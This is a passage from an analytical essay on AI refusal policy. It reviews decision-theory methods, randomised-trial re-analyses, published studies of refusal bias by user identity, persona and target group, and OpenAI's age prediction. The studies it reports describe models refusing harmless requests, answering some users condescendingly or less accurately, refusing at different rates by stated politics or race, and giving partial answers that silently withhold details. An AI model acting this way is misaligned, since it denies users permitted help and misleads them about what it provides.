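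That guarantee does not transfer well to severe misuse. The policy begins by trying every option once. It also learns from each outcome before the next person arrives, whereas harm from an AI answer may take months to appear. Kock and colleagues themselves object to algorithms that maximise information, because using them means knowingly treating some people worse in order to learn. Patients can consent to a medical trial, but most victims of an AI provider's experiment would be outsiders who had not agreed to it.

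### Bounding the missing effects

The alternative is to work out how bad the missing outcomes could be, without filling them in. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, 2021) start from an existing deterministic rule. Where a new rule would make the same decision as the old one, the data give the outcome. Where it would differ, they assume a limit on how quickly average outcomes or effects can change between similar people, which gives a range of possible values. They then choose the rule with the best worst case over that range.

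If the assumption holds and the sample is unlimited, the new rule is never worse than the old one, because keeping the old rule is always an option. With a finite sample, the method widens the ranges to allow for sampling error, and the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and up to a margin of error. This caution can limit the improvement. In one of the paper's simulated examples, the safe rule raises welfare by 2.5%, while the best rule would raise it by 4.2%.

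Their main application is a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release people before trial. It flags anyone with four or more points, out of a possible six here, as at elevated risk of a new violent crime. A trial of 1,891 cases randomised whether the judge saw the assessment. But the score alone determined the flag, so the trial had no overlap for the flag itself, since no score had both flagged and unflagged people.

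Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the cutoff can safely rise from four points to six if a violent crime is less than 11 times as bad as a flag. This would remove 95% of the flags. If a violent crime is worse than that, the safe choice is to keep the existing cutoff. They also looked for a better rule for recommending cash bail, but the data were too noisy to justify any change.

The result for flags depends heavily on the assumed limits. Among unflagged people, the estimated effect of showing the judge the assessment hardly varied with the number of points, so the researchers assumed that it would stay similar for people with more points. Among flagged people, the estimate jumped between five and six points, so the data gave almost no information about the effect of flagging people with fewer than four. The researchers used a rule of thumb to set each limit at three times the largest difference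 between neighbouring estimates, and they used an 80% confidence level. Few people would agree that a crime is less bad than 11 flags without first asking how much a flag increases the chance of jail.

They also tried assuming a form for the outcomes or effects. If each risk factor adds a fixed amount, unlimited data would determine all the missing values. If pairs of factors can interact, more than 75% of the maximum uncertainty remains, even without sampling error.

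An AI provider could apply the same reasoning to its refusal cutoff. Suppose that 0.5% of answered requests scoring just under 0.5 lead to harm, and that the provider assumes this rate rises by at most one percentage point for each 0.1 of score. The rate then stays below the break-even level of 2% for scores under 0.65, so the provider can move its cutoff there. After the move, it will have outcomes for requests up to 0.65 and can repeat the calculation. The danger is that the harm rate jumps suddenly above the old cutoff, which data from below that cutoff would not reveal. This could happen if, for example, requests scoring above 0.6 tend to be for working attack code while those below are for explanations.

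Ben-Michael and colleagues measure regret against the existing rule rather than an oracle, which can change the decision. At a score of 0.7, the harm rate in the example could be anywhere from 0 to 2.5%, so answering a request is worth between +1 and −0.25 units. The safe choice relative to the existing rule is to keep refusing all of these requests, whereas Manski's formula, which measures regret against an oracle, recommends answering a randomly chosen 80% of them. Using the existing rule as the baseline is easier to defend when the possible harm is severe. For ordinary requests, it would let a provider that started out refusing too much continue to do so and justify this by its own lack of data.

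## Re-analyses of randomised trials outside AI

In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa and colleagues use data from three randomised trials, on mentoring, job training and aspirin, to look for cases where an intervention helps some people and hurts others who look the same to the decision-maker. Theorems cannot show how often this happens. They also calculate the rule that a regret-averse planner would choose, but they did not test any of these rules on new people.

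### Mentoring in German schools

Resnjanskij, Ruhose and colleagues (2023), in *Can Mentoring Alleviate Family Disadvantage in Adolescence?*, followed 308 teenagers at 19 schools who had applied for a university student as a mentor. Where applicants outnumbered mentors, the researchers paired similar applicants and drew lots for a mentor within each pair. A year later they had results for 304 of the teenagers, and they combined maths grades, patience, social skills and career plans into one index.

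The offer of a mentor raised this index by 0.64 standard deviations for low-status teenagers, who made up 46% of the sample, and lowered it by 0.22 for the rest. Teenagers counted as low-status if they were born abroad, or if they had few books at home and either a single parent or no parent with a degree. Mentoring everybody gives the lowest mean regret, but regret-averse planners would mentor fewer teenagers.

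| Share offered a mentor | Regret, low-status | Regret, higher-status | Mean regret | Inequality index, α = 2 | Inequality index, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (best for α = 1) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 88% (best for α = 2) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 82% (best for α = 3) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Under the 88% rule, 12 of every 100 applicants go without a mentor. Five or six of them are low-status teenagers who each lose 0.64, and the others are higher-status teenagers who each avoid a loss of 0.22. Mean regret rises by almost a fifth. Even the regret-averse planner's own measure, the equally distributed equivalent for α = 2, improves only slightly, falling from about 0.16 to 0.15.

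The recommendation also depends on an estimate that may have the wrong sign. A fractional rule is best only if mentoring harms teenagers who are not low-status. The trial gives strong evidence that mentoring helps low-status teenagers more than others, but weak evidence that it harms the others. The estimated effect on the others is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to +0.05. If the effect on low-status teenagers is held at 0.64, the best share for α = 2 is 60% when the effect on the others is −0.49 and 100% when it is +0.05.

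Resnjanskij and colleagues also split the sample by each part of their status measure separately. The last column below shows the results of applying the squared-regret formula to their estimates.

| How the sample is split | Effect on disadvantaged | Effect on others | Best share, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined measure | +0.64 | −0.22 | 88% |
| Few books at home | +0.56 | −0.19 | 88% |
| No parent with a degree | +0.26 | −0.06 | 98% |
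| Single parent | +0.24 | +0.11 | 100% |
| Born abroad | +0.75 | +0.06 | 100% |

None of the negative effects is statistically significant. But the researchers suspected before the trial that mentoring might displace useful support from better-off families, which makes harm more believable than if they had first thought of it after seeing the data.

The squared-regret rule has a practical advantage here because the share of teenagers it assigns to mentoring changes gradually. By the combined measure, only 24% of all German teenagers are low-status. If mentoring had the same effects on low-status and other teenagers nationally as it did in the trial, the average effect would be about −0.01. A planner with α = 1 would then switch from mentoring everybody to mentoring nobody, while one with α = 2, the squared-regret rule, would reduce the share mentored from 88% to 73%.

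Both planners do worse than a planner who can use family background. In *Mentoring Improves the School-to-work Transition of Disadvantaged Adolescents* (2024), the same researchers advise aiming the programme at highly disadvantaged teenagers, a rule that has zero regret if the estimates are right.

### Job training in the United States

The National Job Training Partnership Act Study enrolled applicants between 1987 and 1989, according to *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (2024). Economists usually analyse a sample of 9,223 adults. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) reports that the study assigned 6,133 of them to the treatment group and 3,090 to the control group. According to *Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022), the treatment group could get training, help finding a job and other services for 18 months,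 while the control group was excluded from the programme. The outcome is each person's total earnings over the 30 months after assignment.

Kitagawa and colleagues consider a policymaker who may use only education and previous earnings to decide whom to treat, although the data also include gender, race and marital status. They divide people into nine brackets by combining three levels of education with three levels of earnings. The estimated average effect is positive in most brackets, but the squared-regret rule treats only a fraction of the people in some of those positive brackets.

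The main example is the top bracket, people with more than 12 years of schooling and previous earnings above $3,800. The debiased estimate of the average effect in this bracket is +$41, which would mean offering training to everybody. A simpler estimate, which only weights each person by the inverse of the known probability of the assignment they received, is −$3,361, which would mean offering it to nobody. The squared-regret rule offers training to 63% of the bracket.

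The gap between the two estimates is weak evidence of hidden differences, because chance alone can produce one that large. Suppose that people in a bracket earn $25,000 on average with or without the offer. If 64% of them are assigned by chance to the treatment group, instead of the expected two-thirds, the weighted estimate is −$3,000 even though the true effect is zero. The debiased estimate largely corrects for such imbalances.

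Even so, +$41 supports treating everybody only because Kitagawa and colleagues do not subtract the programme's cost, which they put at $774 for each person assigned to treatment. Subtracting it gives −$733, and the mean-regret rule then treats nobody in the bracket.

The 63% share may reflect hidden differences between workers. If the average effect is close to zero and there are only two kinds of worker, a share of 63% means the offer helps about 37% of workers and harms the other 63% by a smaller amount each. That is possible, but the data are noisy. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) divides the same people into 12 groups by education alone and finds no significant effect at the 5% level in 11 of them. Estimates for finer groups, such as married women with a given education and income, are even less certain. *Inference on Welfare and Value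 Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2025) also reports a wide confidence interval for the total gain from the best rule.

Kitagawa and colleagues also calculate the fractions with the plug-in rule, which skips the debiasing step. The two methods give similar answers in many brackets but differ in others. The differences may come from the choice of regression rather than from debiasing, because the plug-in version predicts earnings by ordinary least squares and the debiased version uses lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The methods also disagree for some groups when the researchers replace the brackets with a smooth function of education and earnings.

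Another re-analysis of these data, *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), uses minimax regret. Its scores favour treating people with less education and lower previous earnings, whereas a rule that maximised worst-case welfare would treat nobody. The experiment ran at only 16 of more than 600 training centres (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011), so rules learned from it may not work elsewhere.

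### Aspirin after a stroke

*The International Stroke Trial (IST)* (1997) covered 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals in 36 countries. Doctors could enter a patient only if they were unsure whether to give the trial's two drugs, aspirin and heparin. The trial assigned half of the patients to take aspirin for up to two weeks and the other half to avoid it. Six months later, 62.2% of the aspirin group and 63.5% of the other group were dead or dependent on other people's help. The difference of 1.3 percentage points was not quite statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for the severity of each stroke.

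Kitagawa and colleagues use data on 18,304 of these patients, with 39 recorded features, and imagine a doctor who decides whom to give aspirin by age alone. The estimated average effect of aspirin is beneficial at every age they consider, from 39 to 92, so everyone gets it under the mean-regret rule. Under the squared-regret rule, between 25% and 75% of patients get it at most ages, and about half of those aged 75 to 85 do. They conclude that treating everyone could seriously harm some patients.

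For the best share to be 50%, aspirin would have to do a lot of harm to some patients. If it helped 90% of patients and harmed 10%, it would have to cut the risk of death or dependency by 2.2 points in the first group and raise it by 6.5 points in the second to produce both that share and an average benefit of 1.3 points. Whatever the sizes of the two groups, the harm would be at least about 6 points.

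Aspirin's most obvious potential harm is bleeding. In the trial, it led to 5 extra cases per 1,000 patients of bleeding outside the skull that was fatal or needed a transfusion, but only 2 per 1,000 among patients not also allocated heparin. Even if all 5 cases occurred in the same tenth of patients and every one left the patient dead or dependent, the rate of death or dependency in that group would rise by 5 percentage points.

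Noise in the estimated effects is another possible explanation. Suppose aspirin helps everybody equally, so the right share to treat is 100% for any α, but the errors have a standard deviation twice the true effect. In a large sample, the plug-in rule would treat about 83% of patients and the debiased rule about 46%. An analyst who checked the total weight in the debiased calculation would notice the problem, because the total would be negative. If the errors were smaller than the effect, the debiased rule would correctly treat everybody.

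Errors of that size are plausible for aspirin. The standard error of the average benefit is 0.7 points for the whole trial, but about 2.2 points for a group containing a tenth of the patients, which is larger than the average benefit. However, the plug-in shares are only slightly higher than the debiased ones, not far higher as in the calculation, which counts against this explanation. Researchers could test for real harm by using half of the trial to predict which patients aspirin would hurt, then comparing outcomes with and without aspirin among such patients in the other half.

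The three re-analyses show that hidden differences of the estimated size would change the recommendation from treating everyone to treating a fraction. They are much weaker evidence that the differences are real. The researchers also avoided most of the difficulties an AI provider would have. They knew each person's chance of treatment and could measure nearly everyone's outcome in the mentoring and stroke trials, and patients could not change their age to get a different decision.

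### Would a lottery for aspirin be acceptable?

If doctors gave aspirin to a random half of stroke patients, they would lose half of its average benefit, which by the trial's estimate means 650 more people dead or dependent per 100,000 patients. Patients who knew only their own age would all choose aspirin, so random selection would impose on them a risk that none would choose. It would also not protect the patients whom aspirin harms, since half of them would still receive it.

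The original trial also assigned aspirin at random. This was justified because its doctors did not yet know whether the drug worked and the answer has helped later patients, but those reasons do not justify a permanent lottery.

The doctor in the example can also do better by looking at more than age. The trial's hospitals reported features such as blood pressure and level of consciousness by telephone before each patient was assigned, so doctors can learn them before deciding on treatment. Trial doctors were also told not to enter patients with an active ulcer or recent stomach bleeding. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that a fraction can be read as a "probabilistic recommendation" instead of an actual allocation. For aspirin, only that reading makes sense to me as a guide to practice. Under it, a fraction near one half is a reason to find out more about the patient instead of choosing at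 random.

Mentoring suits a lottery much better because places are scarce. Before the trial, some sites used a coin flip when too many teenagers applied. If there are mentors for fewer than 82% of applicants, planners with α = 1, 2 and 3 all recommend filling every place, so regret aversion has no effect on how many people get a mentor.

Human review of sampled sessions is the AI provider's intervention most like mentoring. Staff can read only some sessions, and a user loses little if theirs is picked. Randomly refusing urgent medical questions would be more like withholding aspirin, because the person refused may need the answer immediately.

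The argument that everyone would reject the lottery does not apply to identity checks, because legitimate users would rather not be checked, while potential victims want risky users to be checked. But the argument for finding out more does apply, so a provider should look for a better sign of risk before it draws lots.

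## Experiments on how AI refusals depend on the user

The trials in the previous section randomised who received an intervention. Researchers who look for unequal refusals by AI models instead randomise what the prompt says about people. They keep the request the same and count how often the model refuses. A model's refusals amount to a rule, so any detail that changes them is in practice a feature the rule can use, even if the provider never chose it.

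Researchers run three kinds of test that are easy to confuse, partly because "persona" can mean either an invented user or a role the model plays.

| Test | Example prompt | Meaning of a gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| User | "I am a Muslim woman. Is this comment offensive?" | The model treats users differently |
| Persona | "Would a Muslim woman find this comment offensive?" | The model declines to speak for some groups |
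| Target | "Write an offensive comment about Muslim women." | The model protects some groups more than others |

Only a user test directly measures how refusals fall on different users.

None of these tests can show whether a difference is justified, because the researchers invent the users and nobody acts on the answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that answering a type of request brings 1 unit of benefit, that a resulting harm does 50 units of damage, and that a model refuses 30% of requests from group A and 20% from group B. A provider that minimises mean regret would answer everyone if 1% of answers led to harm in both groups, and refuse everyone if 3% did. If the rate were 3% in A and 1% in B, it would refuse everyone in A and nobody in B, so the model's 10-point gap would be too small. The test gives the same result in all three cases because it measures the share of requests refused,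 δ, but not the treatment effect, τ. Researchers can avoid this problem only by choosing requests that are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, so that it is already clear whether the model should answer.

### Users who state who they are

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of the user. When the user asked for a conservative argument or policy, the model refused liberals 76% of the time and conservatives 44%. When the user asked for a liberal one, it refused liberals 40% of the time and conservatives 68%. A user's stated politics did not significantly affect how often the model refused requests for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. It did refuse these requests more often from younger users,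 women and Asian Americans, and 5% more from fans of the Los Angeles Chargers football team than from fans of the Philadelphia Eagles.

The demographic results are weaker than they look because each identity had only five biographies, all written by ChatGPT. When the researchers compared two sets of biographies for the same race, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so details other than the stated identity can produce a gap. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly. The researchers also kept only requests that the model refused for some users but not for all, which selects borderline cases where gaps are likely to be largest.

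*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested GPT-4 and a LLaMA model with 30 requests for career advice. Both models answered every request for each of eight identities, which varied by age, gender and nationality. There is rarely a reason to refuse career advice, so this test had little chance of finding a difference in refusal rates between groups. Even with no refusals in 30 requests, a group's true refusal rate could be as high as about 10%.

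Exam questions are a better choice because they are harmless and some models still refuse them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography of the user. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else. The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones.

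In addition to the refusals, all three models gave less educated users and non-native speakers fewer correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. A wrong answer can be worse than a refusal because the user may not notice the error.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked whether a model reacts to who users are or to the words they use to describe themselves. They had two open models complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia. Some prompts stated the user's race or nationality, while others only implied it by phrasing the instruction in dialect. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was White.

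The difference between stating an identity and stating none was larger. Gemma gave an evasive reply to about 28% of requests from the Black user, about 19% from users who said they were White or Singaporean, and 4% when the prompt had no biography. The figure was 5% when the instruction was in African American English and no race was stated. This suggests that the model reacted mainly to the biography, although the researchers used only one wording per dialect and so cannot separate the effect of the dialect from that of the wording. It is also unclear how many of the evasive replies were related to safety. Only 38 of 1,743 were explicit refusals. In others, the model asked for the full prompt, which is a natural response to an incomplete sentence.

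The newest models in these tests are Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues wrote 2,700 user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. They asked models to rate political statements on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of first attempts that three of the models refused.

| Model | All users | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
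|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time, and no attribute changed that rate by as much as five percentage points. Apart from the two Llama models, every open-weight model with enough data refused less than 1% of the time. The effect of race differed even within the Llama family. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most (43%) and White users less than almost any other group (27%), while Llama 4 Scout refused White users most. A provider therefore has to repeat the test for each new version.

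Haiku declined to rate a statement about abortion 72% of the time. A user loses little from such a refusal, and a provider might want it. But a policy of staying out of politics doesn't justify declining more often for conservatives. The models that did answer also moved their ratings towards the user's stated ideology, so a provider that looked only at refusals would miss most of the difference in treatment.

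### Roles the model plays

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), the largest persona test, found that the choice of model affected refusals more than the persona did. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues combined 15 personas with 16 open models, nine wordings and three tasks that give no good reason to refuse. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% when rating politeness and 14.7% when rating offensiveness. Knowing the model shifted the expected refusal rate most on average, followed by knowing the task, the persona and the wording.

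This ranking depends on which models the researchers included. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The two Llama 2 models account for about 70% of all refusals on that task, so the variation between models would have been smaller without them. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused less than older ones, but Gemma's refusal rate rose from 0.2% for the first 7B model to 13% for the next-generation 9B model.

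Personas made a large difference to some models' refusal rates. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of offensiveness prompts that named a persona and none of the others. Across models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a White one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. The high figure for White personas suggests that any mention of race makes these models more cautious.

These numbers are refusal rates for questions about Black or White people, not for Black or White users. The prompts asked, for example, whether a Black person would say that one sentence contradicts another. A model that refuses may be declining to generalise about Black people, which is sometimes sensible. Models that do answer for a group can get it wrong. In *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026), five models filled in a questionnaire on abortion stigma for 627 invented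 women. Four of the models portrayed Black women as more worried about being judged than White women, the reverse of the pattern among real patients.

Some effects of personas on refusals are close to noise. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that personas with nearly the same meaning had different refusal rates, so it compared the spread of rates within each persona category with the spread among neutral control personas. Only ideologies, political figures and certain professions varied more than the controls in every model.

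In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) assigned roles to four Chinese models and asked them for good, bad or "toxic" remarks about 240 social groups, which produced over 1.4 million texts. They compared refusal rates between male and female roles for six types of prompt in each model. In 11 of these 24 comparisons, the model refused significantly more often when playing a woman, and no comparison showed a significant difference in the other direction. But many of the roles were public figures or types such as "Female Businesspersons" and "Male Global Politicians", so the male and female sets differed in more than gender.

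The researchers also sent a selection of prompts ten times each, as separate requests with no memory of earlier ones. The share that Qwen refused fell from about 30% to under 20%, and Ernie's fell from 20% to about 8%. Earlier attempts could not have influenced later ones, so the fall probably reflects how the researchers counted refusals. In their main analysis, they count a prompt as refused only if the model refuses it every time. If they counted repeated attempts the same way, these refusals were partly random, though nobody designed them to be, and a user could often get an answer by asking again.

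### Requests about different groups

When tests vary the group that a harmful request targets, the usual concern is that the model will answer when it should refuse. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay on why members of a group should not hold important jobs. They filled in each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among nationalities, refusal rates were consistently high for requests about Mexicans and low for requests about Americans, Canadians and French people. The models also refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about Taoists. They refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women, except for GPT-4o, which showed no significant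 difference by gender.

Since every request was harmful, the groups with higher refusal rates were better protected. The Chinese models had a similar pattern. Liu, Feng and colleagues report more refusals when the target was a sexual orientation, disability, race or religion than when it was an age group or education level.

A high refusal rate is desirable only if the requests are harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out that raw rates can mislead, because benchmarks include some groups more often in toxic prompts and others more often in benign ones. After adjusting for this, it found that models gave disabled people weaker protection against attacks than they gave prominent racial and religious groups. The worst case was a regional model, Airavata, which complied with 9% of harmful prompts about mental disability. The paper also found that models can refuse a harmless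 prompt just because it names a group. These refusals probably burden members of the group most, since people often ask about groups they belong to. A user test that never mentions the group in the request would miss these refusals.

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes "from" one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. The experiment is closer to a test of how refusals depend on the joke's target than of how they depend on the user. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for jokes from a wealthy person about a poor one than for the reverse. For Grok 4, the gap was under 4 points.

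The swap changes both the speaker and the target of the joke, so the gap does not measure a penalty on wealthy speakers. To isolate the speaker's effect, the researchers also requested the same jokes with no speaker named. In the examples they give, naming a speaker changed the refusal rate by at most 20 percentage points, which suggests that much of the larger gaps comes from whom the joke mocks. The speaker is also a character in the request, who may have nothing in common with the user typing it.

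### When the safe answer depends on the user

A model should sometimes refuse a request from one user and answer the same request from another. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark for responses that are safe for most people but dangerous for a particular group. For instance, a fasting plan may be harmless to most adults but not to someone with an eating disorder. Refusing such a request has a negative treatment effect for most users and a positive one for a few, so a model that treats everyone alike will fail one of these groups. The same reasoning could justify some of the extra refusals that GPT-3.5 gave to teenagers, though not those it gave to women.

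A model is safe under the benchmark's definition if it identifies the danger to the particular user and refuses. This definition omits the downside of refusing users who merely resemble the vulnerable group. Identifying the danger also depends on the model having the relevant fact about the user, which the user may not mention.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues gave nine models 45 neutral-looking requests, such as one for classic jokes, with either a benign or a malicious motive attached. The models often complied when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious, though users can lie about their motives as easily as about their profession.

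### How people experience a refusal

The same study provides evidence on burden, which the tests above do not measure. Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each person eight requests with assigned motives, half benign and half malicious. Participants read a prepared response to each request and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration.

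The responses were of five types: full answers, flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, refusals that offered related information, and *partial compliance*. Partial compliance meant giving general information without details that anyone could act on, with no mention that anything was withheld.

Participants rated full answers highest and partial compliance second. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings, while whether the response matched the participant's expectations mattered most. Yet the nine models seldom used partial compliance. Most of them more often refused, either outright or with an explanation, and the *reward models* that developers use to score answers during training often ranked partial compliance last among the alternatives to a full answer.

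Providers can therefore give partial answers as well as refusing or answering in full, and this can change which policy is best. In the invented profile, 20% of users are risky. If a refusal has the same effects as the identity check, it imposes a burden of 1 unit per user and prevents 4 units of harm per risky user. Its average effect is −0.2, so answering in full is better than refusing. If a partial answer has half the burden and prevents 90% as much harm as a refusal, its average effect is 0.2 × 3.6 − 0.5 = +0.22, which makes it the best of the three. If it prevents only half as much harm, its effect is −0.1 and a full answer is best again. At half the burden, a partial answer is better than a full one only if it prevents more than 62.5% as much harm as a refusal. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much harm partial answers prevent, so a provider would have to find out, for example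 by having experts use partial answers to attempt a dangerous task.

Participants' ratings are also an imperfect measure of burden. They were role-playing and did not need the information. They preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious, and nobody in the survey represented the victims. A partial answer may also harm the user more than an immediate rating reflects. Users who do not realise that an answer is incomplete may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere, as they would know to do after a flat refusal. A provider could avoid this by saying what it has left out, but the study did not test this. Responses that openly declined before offering something else were rated lower than partial compliance.

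## What deployed age checks, identity checks and monitoring show

Laboratory tests of refusals use invented users, but providers already restrict real accounts based on a few features. These providers publish much more about their rules than about the results. OpenAI explains which signals it uses and how users can appeal, but its descriptions of age prediction and cybersecurity checks include no error rates. The available figures come from a newspaper report, an outside test and the companies themselves, which have published a few figures on how often their systems refuse or intervene.

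### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has given. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

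If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, or OpenAI is not confident about the user's age, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Since August 2026, these accounts have received a version called ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 also gets this version.

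An adult placed in teen mode by mistake can send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. In January, OpenAI promised that these adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Under the narrower current terms, adults whose accounts have moved into teen mode after an updated prediction can verify at any time, but others must check whether verification is available to them.

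The law in some places, including Italy, requires users to verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age*. Providers there don't have to decide whom to check or guess who is a minor, but every adult has to go through a check.

A minor whom ChatGPT treats as an adult can also appeal, by selecting "I'm under 18" and starting the same verification process. Parents cannot complete it for them, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Adults who lose features have a reason to appeal, but teenagers who gain them usually don't, so appeals will mostly correct cases where an adult was treated as a minor.

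### How often the age model is wrong

The only public error rate is second-hand. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The 12% rate probably doesn't apply to all of the about 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week, because those who give their real age get the protections without any prediction. If it did, 12 million of them would get the adult version.

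No public figure shows how often adults are classed as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, including paying subscribers. The complaints show that this happens but not how often, because many affected adults may not have complained. One user quoted in the article would rather delete their account than send a selfie, and people who leave for that reason don't appear in the appeal records.

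The rate matters because most users are adults. All figures in the table below are invented. The first row shows a model that misclassifies 10% of minors and 10% of adults.

| Share of accounts that are minors | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors flagged per 1,000 accounts | Adults flagged per 1,000 accounts | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
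| 3% | 10% | 10% | 27 | 97 | 78% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 95 | 180 | 65% |

In the first row, the model classifies 90% of accounts correctly, but half of the people it flags are adults. The second row may be closer to OpenAI's situation, because the model is mainly needed for accounts whose users say they are adults, and minors should be rarer among those users than among all users.

If a provider chooses the safer version in doubtful cases, as in the third row, the model can find five more minors than in the first row but also restrict 90 more adults. That is worthwhile only if protecting a minor does at least 18 times as much good as restricting an adult does harm.

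OpenAI could estimate both error rates without changing anyone's access. Each successful appeal identifies an adult wrongly flagged as a minor, so appeals give a minimum for that error rate. To estimate how many minors it misses, OpenAI could ask a random sample of unflagged users to verify their age. In the first row, 10 of the 820 unflagged accounts, or 1.2%, belong to minors. If minors and adults were equally willing to take part, a sample of 2,000 would measure that share with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Minors would probably be less willing, so this estimate would also be a minimum.

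The rate could also vary widely between groups. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics may lead the model to misclassify adults as minors. If so, night workers and schoolteachers would have to prove their age more often than other adults. Doing so would be harder for people without an accepted ID or a working camera.

### An outside test of whether the model finds teenagers

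The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after the launch of teen mode. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The rating combines whether OpenAI identifies teenage users with whether teen mode protects them once they are identified, and these questions need separate answers.

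Most of the test accounts gave an age under 18, so they provide no evidence on the first question. To test age prediction, the researchers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 conversations, asking about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In some prompts, they stated that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated this age, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode or had to verify an age.

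OpenAI classifies accounts, so the number of accounts matters more here than the number of prompts. If the test used five accounts, the result would be consistent with a system that finds up to 45% of such users within a week. A week may also be too short for a model that relies on patterns of use over time, and adult testers working through a list may not use ChatGPT the way teenagers do. The test is therefore weak evidence about the overall miss rate. It is better evidence of a specific defect, that a user can tell ChatGPT they are 13 without promptly receiving any protection.

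### Whether teen mode protects the teenagers it finds

For the second question, three psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and picked out 201 that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The researchers sent the same prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
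|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in the share with any resource amounts to about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. Some changes for single topics are too large to be easily explained by chance. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

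In the same test, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the experts judged that none of the 30 called for one. The institute worries that teenagers who see too many of these referrals will stop reading them.

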